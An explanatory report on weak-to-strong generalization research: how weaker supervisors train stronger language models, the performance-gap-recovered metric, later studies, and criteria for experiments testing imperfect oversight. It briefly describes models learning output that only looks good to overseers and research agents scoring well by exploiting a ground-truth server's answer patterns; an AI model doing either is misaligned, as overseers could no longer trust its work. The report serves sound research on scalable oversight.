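# What "weak-to-strong" means in research on generative models, and which kinds of experiment test imperfect oversight

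## What weak-to-strong first meant, and the other uses of the name

In research on language models, "weak-to-strong" describes methods in which a less capable model helps to train, steer or assess a more capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a narrower meaning than many later writers give it. They used it to mean training a strong model on labels from a weak one and checking whether the strong model ends up better than its teacher.

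The experiment stood in for a problem that nobody could yet study directly. Developers shape the behaviour of chat models largely by having people judge the output, which works as long as the judges can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues imagine a model, more capable than any person, that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Its overseers (the people or models whose answers and judgements train or assess it) could not reliably say whether the code did what the user asked, whether it was safe to run, or whether the model answered questions about it honestly. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes humans as "weak supervisors" relative to such models and proposes an analogy in which a small model takes the place of the human and a large present-day model takes the place of the superhuman one.

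The difficulty has since become less hypothetical. *Trust Functions*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the observation that language models sometimes surpass people on complex tasks, so developers can no longer take reliable human supervision for granted.

### How developers train a language model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.4 given the first, the whole answer has a probability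 of 0.2. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. They can then compare two models by subtracting one model's log-probability for an answer from the other's.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of writing. The text itself supplies the answers, so no annotator has to, as Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in training, and a base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining. Base models have learned a great deal, but they mostly just continue text. According to Burns and colleagues, the base version of GPT-4 does not readily follow instructions.

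Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Developers collect questions x with example answers y and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. They do this by minimising the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the model's probability of answer y given question x. Someone has to write the example answers, and the model can also learn their faults.

Preference tuning needs less from the overseer, who only has to compare answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two or more answers to the same question and mark the best. Developers then train a reward model to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. The language model writes new answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to raise their scores. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) credits this loop with much of the instruction-following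 of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also covers direct alignment algorithms. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With either method, the model moves towards what the overseer prefers, even where the overseer is wrong.

### The experiment of December 2023

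Burns and colleagues wanted to know how much performance a model loses when its overseer makes mistakes. Their procedure applies to any task with a dataset and a score.

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth, meaning correct answers that do not depend on any weak supervisor. The small model is now the weak supervisor, the substitute for a human overseer, and the researchers record its test score.
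2. The weak supervisor answers a held-out set of examples, which it has not met in training. Its answers, mistakes included, are the weak labels. In the classification tasks they are soft labels: the supervisor passes on its probability for each answer and not just its verdict.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student. It gets no ground truth at all.
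4. They fine-tune the same large pretrained model afresh, this time on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues read as everything the strong model knows about the task.
5. They compute the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student score − weak supervisor score) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor score)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, a PGR of 1 means that training on weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones, and a negative PGR means that the student does worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion on text classification, with test data of a different kind from the training data. The supervisor scored 68.17%, the student 68.60% and the ceiling 72.15%, so the PGR was 0.43 /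 3.98, or about 11%. In the same comparison, a Bayesian method that drew on three weak models scored 67.03%, only 1.14 points below the weak supervisor, but its PGR was about −29%. When the supervisor and ceiling are only four points apart, small differences in accuracy become large differences in PGR, so readers need the raw scores as well.

A student that perfectly met the training objective in step 3 would reproduce every mistake in the weak labels and score the same as its supervisor, for a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues expected students to do better because, they argue, a strong pretrained model already represents the task well. The weak supervisor then only has to elicit what the model has already learned, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough to indicate which task is meant.

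On 22 binary language-classification tasks, plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap, although the median for the smallest supervisor and the largest student was only about 25%. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label, raised that median to nearly 80%.

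"GPT-2-level" can be misread as meaning GPT-2 itself. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) and other later papers describe GPT-4 as fine-tuned on labels from GPT-2. Burns and colleagues state in a footnote that their models share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data and do not include the released GPT-2. The supervisor and student were therefore trained on the same text, but with very different amounts of computation.

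The experiment also gave evidence on whether students copy their supervisors or use what they already know. After plain fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, and adding the confidence term reduced copying further. On the classification tasks, stopping training when accuracy on ground truth peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but a researcher without ground truth cannot tell when that peak occurs. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited weak labels, plain fine-tuning would end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a large empirical study of training on teacher labels in which this happened. Past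 some number of examples, adding more eliminated the student's advantage, even when the capacity gap between the two models was large.

The main reservation about the paper is that few of its tasks test generators, meaning models that produce open-ended output such as text, code or chess moves. Only the chess puzzles, one of its three groups of tasks, were generative. The student had to write out the best move, and results were more mixed. The 22 language tasks each offered two possible answers. The third group, predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people had preferred, used choices between pairs, and plain fine-tuning recovered roughly a tenth of the gap there.

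Later classification results have been both better and worse than the 2023 figures. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the confidence term gave a PGR of 61% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and −11% on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension set, both with GPT-2 as supervisor. With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as supervisor instead, the BoolQ figure rose to 33%. Despite its strong median result, the method's performance thus depends heavily on the dataset and the supervisor. The method in *Trust Functions* learns which weak labels to trust and discards the rest. The paper reports that students trained on the labels it keeps match, and sometimes beat, students trained on ground truth.

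An experiment in automating the research also nearly closed the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The weak supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 cumulative hours of work, and cost about $18,000.

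There are reasons to discount that number somewhat. All three of the study's datasets were binary classification tasks. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the ground truth and returned a PGR score, which no overseer of a superhuman model would have. On the mathematics data, the agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak supervisor. For this reason, the researchers ran the search only on the chat data. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

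### What else carries the name

OpenAI released its code with the paper and announced a $10 million grants programme for research on aligning superhuman models, with special interest in this line of work. The phrase travelled fast. The reference list of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) holds "weak-to-strong" titles on reasoning, vision models, trustworthiness, preference optimization and debate. Some of these keep the original design and change the task. Others share little with it beyond a smaller and a larger model, and in one case not even that. The main uses are these:

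- Training on written answers stays closest to the original. The weak party is a smaller model that writes out solutions or chains of reasoning, the strong party is a larger model that learns from them, and the larger model's weights change.
- In training on preferences, the weak model (or a reward model built from it) judges which of two answers is better. The strong model is the one that developers tune towards those judgements, and its weights change.
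- Some methods transfer only what tuning changed in a small model. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Allspark*, describe one that compares the small model's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning and uses the log-ratio as a reward for a larger model, whose weights change.
- Decoding guidance leaves the large model's weights alone. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, take a small model in a tuned and an untuned version as the weak party, and use the difference between their log-probabilities to steer what a frozen large model writes.
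- Liang and colleagues themselves have a small model and a frozen large one take turns at writing a single chain of reasoning. Only the small model's weights change, and they change before it ever meets the large one.
- In correction, the weak party is a small model that rewrites a larger model's answers. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, train the small model once and then attach it to many different large ones, whose weights stay as they were.
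- Weight extrapolation involves no small model. For Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the weak parties are two checkpoints of one model, before and after preference tuning. The strong party is a third set of weights, which they compute by going further in the same direction, without any more training.
- Weak judges are people or less capable models that decide which of a stronger model's answers is correct, sometimes after two copies of the stronger model have argued the matter out. An experiment of this kind can run without changing anybody's weights. Burns and colleagues file such work under scalable oversight, which tries to improve the supervision, whereas they set out to get more from a model than its supervision contains.

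Researchers have also used "weak-to-strong" to name a way of getting past a model's refusals, but it involves no overseer, so it does not test oversight.

Two of these groups later dropped the phrase from their papers' titles. The extrapolation paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2025 as *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, with the same five authors and the same method. The *Aligner* preprint of February 2024 had "Weak-to-Strong Correction" in its title, but Ji and colleagues published it at the NeurIPS conference that year as *Aligner: Efficient Alignment by Learning to Correct*. The phrase had described the method only loosely, because the small model learned from corrections written by GPT-4, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and human annotators. Burns and colleagues kept their title when their paper appeared at ICML in July 2024. A search for "weak-to-strong" will therefore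 find methods that have no weak supervisor and miss the published versions of the two renamed papers.

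## What an experiment must contain to test imperfect overseers of superhuman generators

A weaker model can improve a stronger one in many ways, and most of them reveal little about whether imperfect overseers can train generators more capable than themselves. An experiment that tests this would meet six conditions:

1. Training changes the strong model's weights.
2. All task-specific supervision comes from the weaker overseer, including whatever guides the choice of settings and checkpoints.
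3. The output is open-ended, and the overseer can neither reliably produce it nor reliably check it.
4. The researchers score the results against ground truth that the overseer lacked.
5. The researchers compare the student with its supervisor, with the strong ceiling and with the prompted baseline, which is the strong model's score when they only prompt it and do not train it on weak signals.
6. The result plausibly carries over to people supervising superhuman models.

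The checklist is this report's synthesis, not a published standard. Much of it follows from limits that Burns and colleagues acknowledge in their experiment.

### Training on the overseer's signal alone

Condition 1 is needed because the open question is how training on flawed feedback affects a model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two possible effects. The model may learn to produce output that merely looks good to the overseer, or it may learn the intended behaviour because that is the simplest pattern that fits the feedback, and so correct some of the overseer's mistakes. An experiment that doesn't change the weights cannot show which of these training would produce. Burns and colleagues also expect prompting to scale less well than fine-tuning. A prompt with a few examples encourages a model to imitate useful human text, whereas fine-tuning can push it to output what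 it knows, however it learned it.

Condition 2 guards against indirect use of ground truth. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues stopped training according to the student's agreement with weak labels on held-out examples, which a real overseer could also do. They call stopping at the best accuracy on ground truth "cheating". They also admit that they checked their methods against ground truth many times during development. To limit the effect of those checks, they held back the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language tasks until they had settled on their methods.

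A subtler case is the confidence term used by Burns and colleagues, which sets its threshold so that exactly half of the examples in each batch count as positive. This suits datasets that the researchers have balanced in advance, but an overseer looking for malicious code in a large collection of programs would not know what share of them is malicious. The balancing made little difference for most models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few. For unbalanced data, the researchers recommend estimating the proportion from the weak labels.

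The condition allows general pretraining. It also allows the use of ground truth in making the weak supervisor, since that step stands in for whatever a human overseer has learned about the task.

### Open-ended output and independent scores

If the overseer could write good answers or check them reliably, developers could use ordinary fine-tuning or RLHF, and the experiment would not test imperfect oversight. Condition 3 also excludes choices among fixed labels. A classifier with two labels can be wrong in only one way on each example, while a generator can produce any number of bad answers, some of them convincing. Methods for classification also do not always transfer to generation. The balancing step in the confidence term, for example, is practical only when there are few possible labels.

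Among other requests to later researchers, Burns and colleagues ask for two kinds of work that concern this condition: tests on complicated generative tasks, and studies of the effects of optimising a generator against a reward model learned from weak labels. Their own reward-model experiments measure only the reward model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning would search for answers that score highly, including answers that the reward model overrates, and accuracy on a fixed set of replies is a poor guide to how many overrated answers it will find.

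Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did carry out the reinforcement-learning step, but with no overseer. Their algorithm has a pretrained model label its own data. It searches for labels that the model can each predict from all the others, subject to simple rules of logic (if answer A is better than B, then B cannot be better than A). They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them and used it to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The assistant's output is open-ended, and the training changes its weights. However, a production reward model for Claude Opus 4 supplied the scores, and a reward model can give a high score to a convincing wrong answer.

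Condition 4 is needed because, if the overseer or a model with the same blind spots marks the final test, a student that has learned to please the overseer gets a high mark. Researchers therefore need a score that the overseer could not have given. Burns and colleagues note that no such score will exist for work that people cannot evaluate, and that they use one in their experiments for scientific purposes.

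Partial knowledge can sometimes replace full ground truth. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks beyond any single expert and estimates a model's performance from complementary labels, which only mark a particular answer as wrong. For example, suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model with accuracy A will choose the ruled-out option on a fraction q = (1 − A)/3 of the questions, so A = 1 − 3q. If the model chooses it 5% of the time, its accuracy is about 85%, although nobody has identified any correct answers. The calculation needs a fixed list of options, so it does not directly apply to open-ended output.

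### Supervisor, prompted baseline and ceiling

PGR uses only the scores of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, so it can look respectable even when training has made the strong model worse. Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling 80. The PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6. If the same strong model scores 75 when researchers prompt it without training it on the weak labels, then the training has lowered its score by three points. The prompted model would have had a "PGR" of 0.75. Measured from the prompted baseline, the student has recovered (72 − 75)/(80 − 75) = −0.6 of the distance to the ceiling.

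Something like this happened in the 2023 chess experiment. The models had seen chess games in pretraining, so prompting worked well, and some strong students with much weaker supervisors scored below a prompted model of the same size. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also prompted models with five weakly labelled examples. For the largest models, this matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence term generally did better than either.

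In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a more recent case, a small model with expertise in mathematics trains a larger one. The standard form of the method raised the larger model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, from 38.9 to 54.4, but its score on IFBench, which tests instruction-following, fell from 26.3 to 25.9. The 0.4-point drop is too small to prove harm, but detecting it requires the starting score. Comparing the trained model only with the small expert, which scored 26.0 on IFBench, would have shown a near tie.

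A good experiment also reports results on hard examples separately, because an overseer most needs help with those and an average can hide poor results on them. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models beat the prompted baseline on the whole test set. On puzzles rated above 2000, which are too hard for most players, the models did no better than the baseline, or slightly worse.

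The baseline and ceiling also need care. Prompting can understate what a model knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that even a highly optimised prompt often left pretrained Llama models no better than random guessing on their three benchmarks. But choosing the best prompt using ground truth gives the baseline help that the student did not get. Any extra training for the student should also go to the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues began by training their reward models to reproduce chat replies, without using the human preferences between them. They gave the ceiling model the same training, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

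### Two ways in which small models may be too easy a test

An experiment that meets the first five conditions could still give misleading results, because small models differ from human overseers and today's large models are not superhuman at every task. Burns and colleagues name two differences that could make their results too optimistic.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) lists imitation saliency as one difference between its experiment and the supervision of superhuman models. Models trained on human writing learn to predict what people think and say. If developers then train a superhuman model on human judgements, it may learn to predict those judgements, including the errors, instead of giving its own best answer. Today's strong students have not had similar practice predicting the errors of smaller models, which may be why the larger students in the 2023 experiment copied fewer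 of them.

To see how much this matters, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the weak supervisor's verdict to every question. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. In a simpler experiment, they trained only a final layer on top of a frozen model and compared different kinds of error at the same overall accuracy. The student did much better than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on its supervisor when it could reproduce the errors exactly. A PGR measured with a small model as supervisor thus depends on the kinds of error that model makes, and people may make different ones.

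The other difference is pretraining leakage, meaning that the models had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks. GPT-4's pretraining data very probably includes simple science questions like those in the SciQ test set in some form, and its chess games came only from fairly strong players. Weak labels then only have to bring out a skill that the pretraining data already demonstrates. No text demonstrates superhuman skill in this way, so a model might have such skill only in latent form, which may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If they are right, today's prompted baselines are harder to beat than future ones will be, and a student that narrowly misses one now might still beat a later one.

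One experiment in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" avoids leakage. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, supervised a classifier built on DINO, a vision model pretrained on unlabeled images. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering about 42% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling (the PGR). So weak labels can bring out a skill that was never demonstrated in the pretraining data, at least in image classification with the strong model's weights frozen.

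Work from 2026 ties weak-to-strong gains more closely to pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports the same test at 154 checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 317 of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, with a 1-billion-parameter model from each family as supervisor. Over roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints there was no gain over the supervisor. Gains then appeared, grew and levelled off. The accompanying theory treats the student as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, at distance r from the true direction. Near the truth, training on weak labels pulls the student closer with a strength of at least

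μr² − φr

where μ describes how sharply the loss rises away from the truth and φ bounds the supervisor's bias. The expression is positive only while r is greater than φ/μ, so a more biased supervisor leaves the student further away. Pretraining has to put the student near enough for the formula to apply. From a random start, in this theory, even correct labels do not help.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reaches a similar conclusion for two-layer networks. There, pretraining has narrowed a concept to a small region of the space, and the weak supervisor's output picks out the direction within it. The number of training examples required depends on the size of that region rather than that of the whole space.

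These results make leakage a more pressing concern, because they suggest that weak supervision works only on concepts that pretraining has already prepared, and neither paper shows that pretraining prepares superhuman ones. The checkpoint study found that success could be predicted well from how accurately a simple linear classifier read the concept from the model's internal activations (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness). But measuring that accuracy requires correct labels, which overseers of a superhuman model would lack. The evidence also falls short of condition 3, because the checkpoint study trained a linear layer on a frozen model to choose between pairs of replies, and the numerical experiments on two-layer networks used synthetic data.

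### Sandwiching, which uses real people

In sandwiching experiments, people act as the overseers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) credits the idea to Cotra (2021) and Bowman and colleagues (2022), and describes three roles. A non-expert knows what they want but cannot do the task or oversee the model unaided. The model is capable enough to do the task but may not do what the non-expert wants. An expert can evaluate the output reliably. The non-expert supervises the model using an oversight technique, and the researchers measure how far the result falls short of what expert supervision achieves. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between the non-expert's and the expert's.

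The overseer's errors are now human ones, which removes much of the worry about imitation saliency, and the expert supplies the ground truth for condition 4. But the model cannot be better than the expert who checks it, so leakage remains a problem, because experts have written down much of what they know. Many such experiments also don't train a model. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Bowman and colleagues showed that a person consulting a model answered exam questions (MMLU) and questions about long texts (QuALITY) better than either did alone. That tests whether people can get good answers from a model, but not what the model would learn from their judgements.

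Simple consultation is also hard to improve on. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies with human participants. One presented opposing arguments, and the other had the model guide people's research. Neither form of assistance gave an overall advantage.

### Whether partial tests are worth running

One objection is that no present experiment can meet condition 6, so the checklist would reject every experiment. Meeting the condition in full would require a task at which people fail and a reliable way to score it. Researchers usually can't score answers that nobody knows, and answers that people do know may have leaked into the pretraining data through their writing.

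There are exceptions where the correct answer is on record regardless of anyone's skill at the task. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used posts by bloggers who had stated their gender, and asked which of two posts a man had written. Five human annotators reached 60% accuracy on 100 test examples, while a model trained on the true labels reached 80%, as did the model trained on its own self-consistent labels. Prompting with the human labels did clearly worse. The weak overseers here were real people, but the task is a choice between two options, and condition 3 requires much more.

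A test that reproduces only some of the difficulty of overseeing a superhuman model can still refute a method. If a method fails when the overseer's task is easier than it would be with a superhuman model, there is little reason to rely on it in the harder case. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, on methods that use no labels, or labels only for much easier problems. They argue that the usual test sets are too easy because truth is their most prominent feature, right and wrong examples are balanced, and the model is able to answer every question.

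They built datasets without these advantages. In one, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. In another, political statements could be sorted by accuracy or by political leaning, and most methods picked up the leaning even when the question in the prompt was about accuracy. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. This result is stronger evidence against the methods because the researchers had given some of them a little help, using the test score to decide which end of a scale meant "true".

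A method can also fail because the test models are too small. Canavan and colleagues ran the prominent-feature tests on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With a Llama model of that size, the self-labelling method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues did moderately worse than training on true labels, but it matched that training at 70 billion parameters. A failure is therefore stronger evidence against a method if it persists as the models grow.

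Passing a partial test is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on whether the result holds when the set-up changes. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models and checking whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. If they did, it would matter less that most of these experiments use a small model as the supervisor instead of a person.

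## Training a strong model on answers written by a weaker one

When the weak supervisor writes complete answers instead of choosing labels, researchers fine-tune the strong student to reproduce those answers. The student predicts each token from the question and the supervisor's earlier tokens, and the loss penalises it for giving the supervisor's next token a low probability.

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives an example of such a target. Bob has 10 roommates, and John has five more than twice as many, so the correct answer is 25. The weak model left out the doubling, added 5 to 10 and answered 15. A student trained on this text learns to skip the doubling, but it also learns to solve the problem in one short sentence and to state the result at the end. Apart from the missing step, the text is sensible, and even 15 is the correct next token after "10+5=". The loss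 does not distinguish the mistake from the sensible tokens around it.

As with yes/no labels, a student that fit the supervisor's answers perfectly would reproduce the supervisor and have a PGR of zero. But written answers let the student copy the supervisor's style, answer length and faulty reasoning as well as its verdicts.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a linear student trained with squared error inherits only the errors it can represent. A large language model can represent most of what a small one writes, so brief training is probably a better safeguard against the small model's errors than any inability to copy them. The confidence term from the 2023 language tasks also helps little, because it relies on a fixed set of labels, as Yang and colleagues point out.

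They also showed that the way a solution is written can make a large difference, even when the final answer is the same. Gemma-2b, with 2 billion parameters, and a Llama 2 model with 70 billion solved the same word problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions. The researchers kept only the problems on which both models reached the same final answer, which was correct 88% of the time. They then fine-tuned the Llama model on Gemma's solutions and, separately, on its own. GPT-4o judged about 73% of Gemma's solutions and 74% of Llama's to be free of errors, but the Llama model scored 42.9% on the test after training on Gemma's solutions and 59.2% after training on its own.

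With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as supervisor, the two scores were 53.7% and 61.7%. With Mistral-7b, the most accurate of the three supervisors, the difference disappeared. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions that resemble its own.

### The chess experiment and bootstrapping

Burns and colleagues tested generation on chess puzzles from lichess.org. Each puzzle consists of a position and the sequence of best moves that solves it, and the model had to write the first move. The researchers sampled the weak supervisor's moves at temperature 0, which always selects the most probable token. The student was therefore trained on a single move for each puzzle, not on soft labels as in the classification tasks.

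In the chess experiments, performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. If the chess pattern held for human overseers, their supervision would recover less of a model's ability as models improved.

Burns and colleagues split the large gap between supervisor and student into smaller steps, a method alignment researchers call bootstrapping. The weak supervisor labels puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which then labels puzzles for the next one up. They used two intermediate sizes, so each chain took three rounds of training. PGR improved, most for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off with direct training.

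People could in principle do the same by aligning a model slightly more capable than themselves and having it supervise the next. In preliminary experiments, however, the method helped much less outside chess, with small improvements on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences. Burns and colleagues did not find this surprising, because PGR on those tasks had not fallen as the gap between the models widened, which left little loss for smaller steps to prevent.

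*Trust Functions* repeats the chess task with openly available models and gets different results. A Qwen3 supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 38.1% after training on an unfiltered sample of the supervisor's moves, and 39.9% when trained on correct moves instead. The PGR is therefore (38.1 − 6.9)/(39.9 − 6.9), or about 95%. Bootstrapping without a filter added only one point to the score of the largest Qwen student. In the OLMo 2 family, the supervisor was much better, at 28.5%, but the 13-billion-parameter student reached only 38.3% against a ceiling of 54.5%, for a PGR of about 38%. So neither the supervisor's accuracy nor the gap in size is enough to predict how much a student recovers.

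Unlike some of the 2023 students, every student in *Trust Functions* scored higher than its untrained version, but only because all the untrained models scored 0% in that set-up. Those scores may reflect a poor prompt as much as a lack of chess ability.

Chess moves are also a very limited kind of generation. A typical position allows a few dozen legal moves, the answer takes a few characters, and the dataset counts exactly one move as correct. The supervisor can pass on a bad move, but not a faulty argument or a misleading explanation. Even the move marked correct is sometimes doubtful. *Trust Functions* reports that when its filter trusted moves the dataset marked as wrong, the chess engine Stockfish often rated them above the official solution. Longer answers are even harder to score, because there are usually many good ones.

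### Whole solutions to mathematics problems

Yang and colleagues followed the 2023 procedure on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the student. On GSM8K, the student beat its three supervisors by 1.8 to 8.6 points, for PGRs of 8% to 22%. On MATH, it scored 10.0% when supervised by Gemma-2b, which scored 11.6%, for a PGR of −26%.

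On GSM8K, the Llama model scored 56.5% with four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt and its weights unchanged, but only 29.0% after fine-tuning on all of Gemma's solutions. The PGR was still positive, at 8%, even though the fine-tuned model was 27 points below the prompted score. Without examples in the prompt, the model scored at most 18.4%, and the training would have looked like a success against that baseline.

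In the same study, training the strong model on weak solutions did beat prompting it on OlympicArena, a set of very difficult questions. The supervisor was an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion. Of 313 test questions, the supervisor answered 37 correctly and the prompted strong model 27. The student trained on all the weak solutions answered 39 correctly, a clear gain over prompting but only two more than the supervisor. Preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH suggested that prompting already brought out most of what the larger Llama 3 model could do, and that further training made little difference or did harm.

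Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, used longer answers, in which the supervisor reasons step by step for up to 4,096 tokens. Their supervisors were small Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to reason towards correct answers. The students were larger Qwen2.5 models without that training. Each supervisor wrote one answer to every problem in a training set drawn from MATH, and in the basic version of the method the student learned from all of these answers, right or wrong.

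With a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter student's score on the MATH test fell from 60.2% to 52.0%. Its scores also fell on two of the three other mathematics tests and rose on the third. With a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the student improved on all four tests and reached 71.2% on MATH, even though the supervisor scored only 59.0%, slightly less than the student had before this training.

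Yuan and colleagues measure success with a variant of PGR that uses the student's score after reinforcement learning as the ceiling. By that measure, the harmful run recovered 41% of the gap, calculated as (52.0 − 32.2)/(80.2 − 32.2).

| Study and test | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Strong model before training | Student trained on unfiltered weak answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
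| Yang and colleagues, GSM8K | Gemma 2B → Llama 2 70B | 25.2% | 56.5% | 29.0% | about 72% |
| Yang and colleagues, OlympicArena | Llama 3 8B → 70B | 11.8% | 8.6% | 12.5% | none |
| Yuan and colleagues, MATH | Qwen2.5 0.5B → 7B | 32.2% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 80.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues, MATH | Qwen2.5 1.5B → 7B | 59.0% | 60.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues, MATH | Qwen2.5 1.5B → 14B | 59.0% | 62.2% | 70.2% | 80.6% |
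| Yuan and colleagues, MATH | Qwen2.5 7B → 14B | 77.8% | 62.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| *Trust Functions*, chess | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 39.9% |

In the row with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, the supervisor is weak only in size. It scored more than 15 points higher than the student did before training, so the student was learning from a model that was better at the task. The two runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor are more relevant to oversight, because that supervisor was worse at the task than the student.

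Yuan and colleagues conclude that well-structured reasoning matters more in a supervisor than size or accuracy, and that even partly incorrect reasoning can help. It is plausible that the students mainly learned to reason at length and then applied knowledge they already had. This would be the kind of elicitation Burns and colleagues had in mind. But the supervisors acquired that habit through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and it may be easier to pass on than sound judgement about a task the overseer does not understand.

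### Filtering the weak answers

If some weak answers do harm, researchers can try to remove them before training. Yuan and colleagues kept only the solutions whose final answer was correct. With the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, this raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 71.2% to 79.0%. The paper's headline figure, a recovery of "close to 94%" of the gains of reinforcement learning, comes from this filtered training. Without the filter, the same pair of models recovered 58%. An overseer who does not know the answers could not apply such a filter.

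Yang and colleagues filtered without using the correct answers, by keeping only problems on which the weak and strong models agreed. On GSM8K, with Gemma as supervisor, this raised the student's accuracy from 29.0% to 42.9%. For analysis, they also filtered Gemma's solutions by the correct answers, which raised accuracy to 46.4%. Filtering by agreement therefore achieved about four fifths of the gain from filtering by correct answers on GSM8K. On MATH it achieved less than a fifth, with accuracy at 10.0% unfiltered, 11.0% filtered by agreement and 15.6% filtered by correct answers.

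The likely reason is that agreement between the two models is weaker evidence of a correct answer on hard problems, where an overseer would most need the filter. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was the supervisor, 90% of the answers both models agreed on were correct on GSM8K, but only 46% were correct on the harder MATH benchmark.

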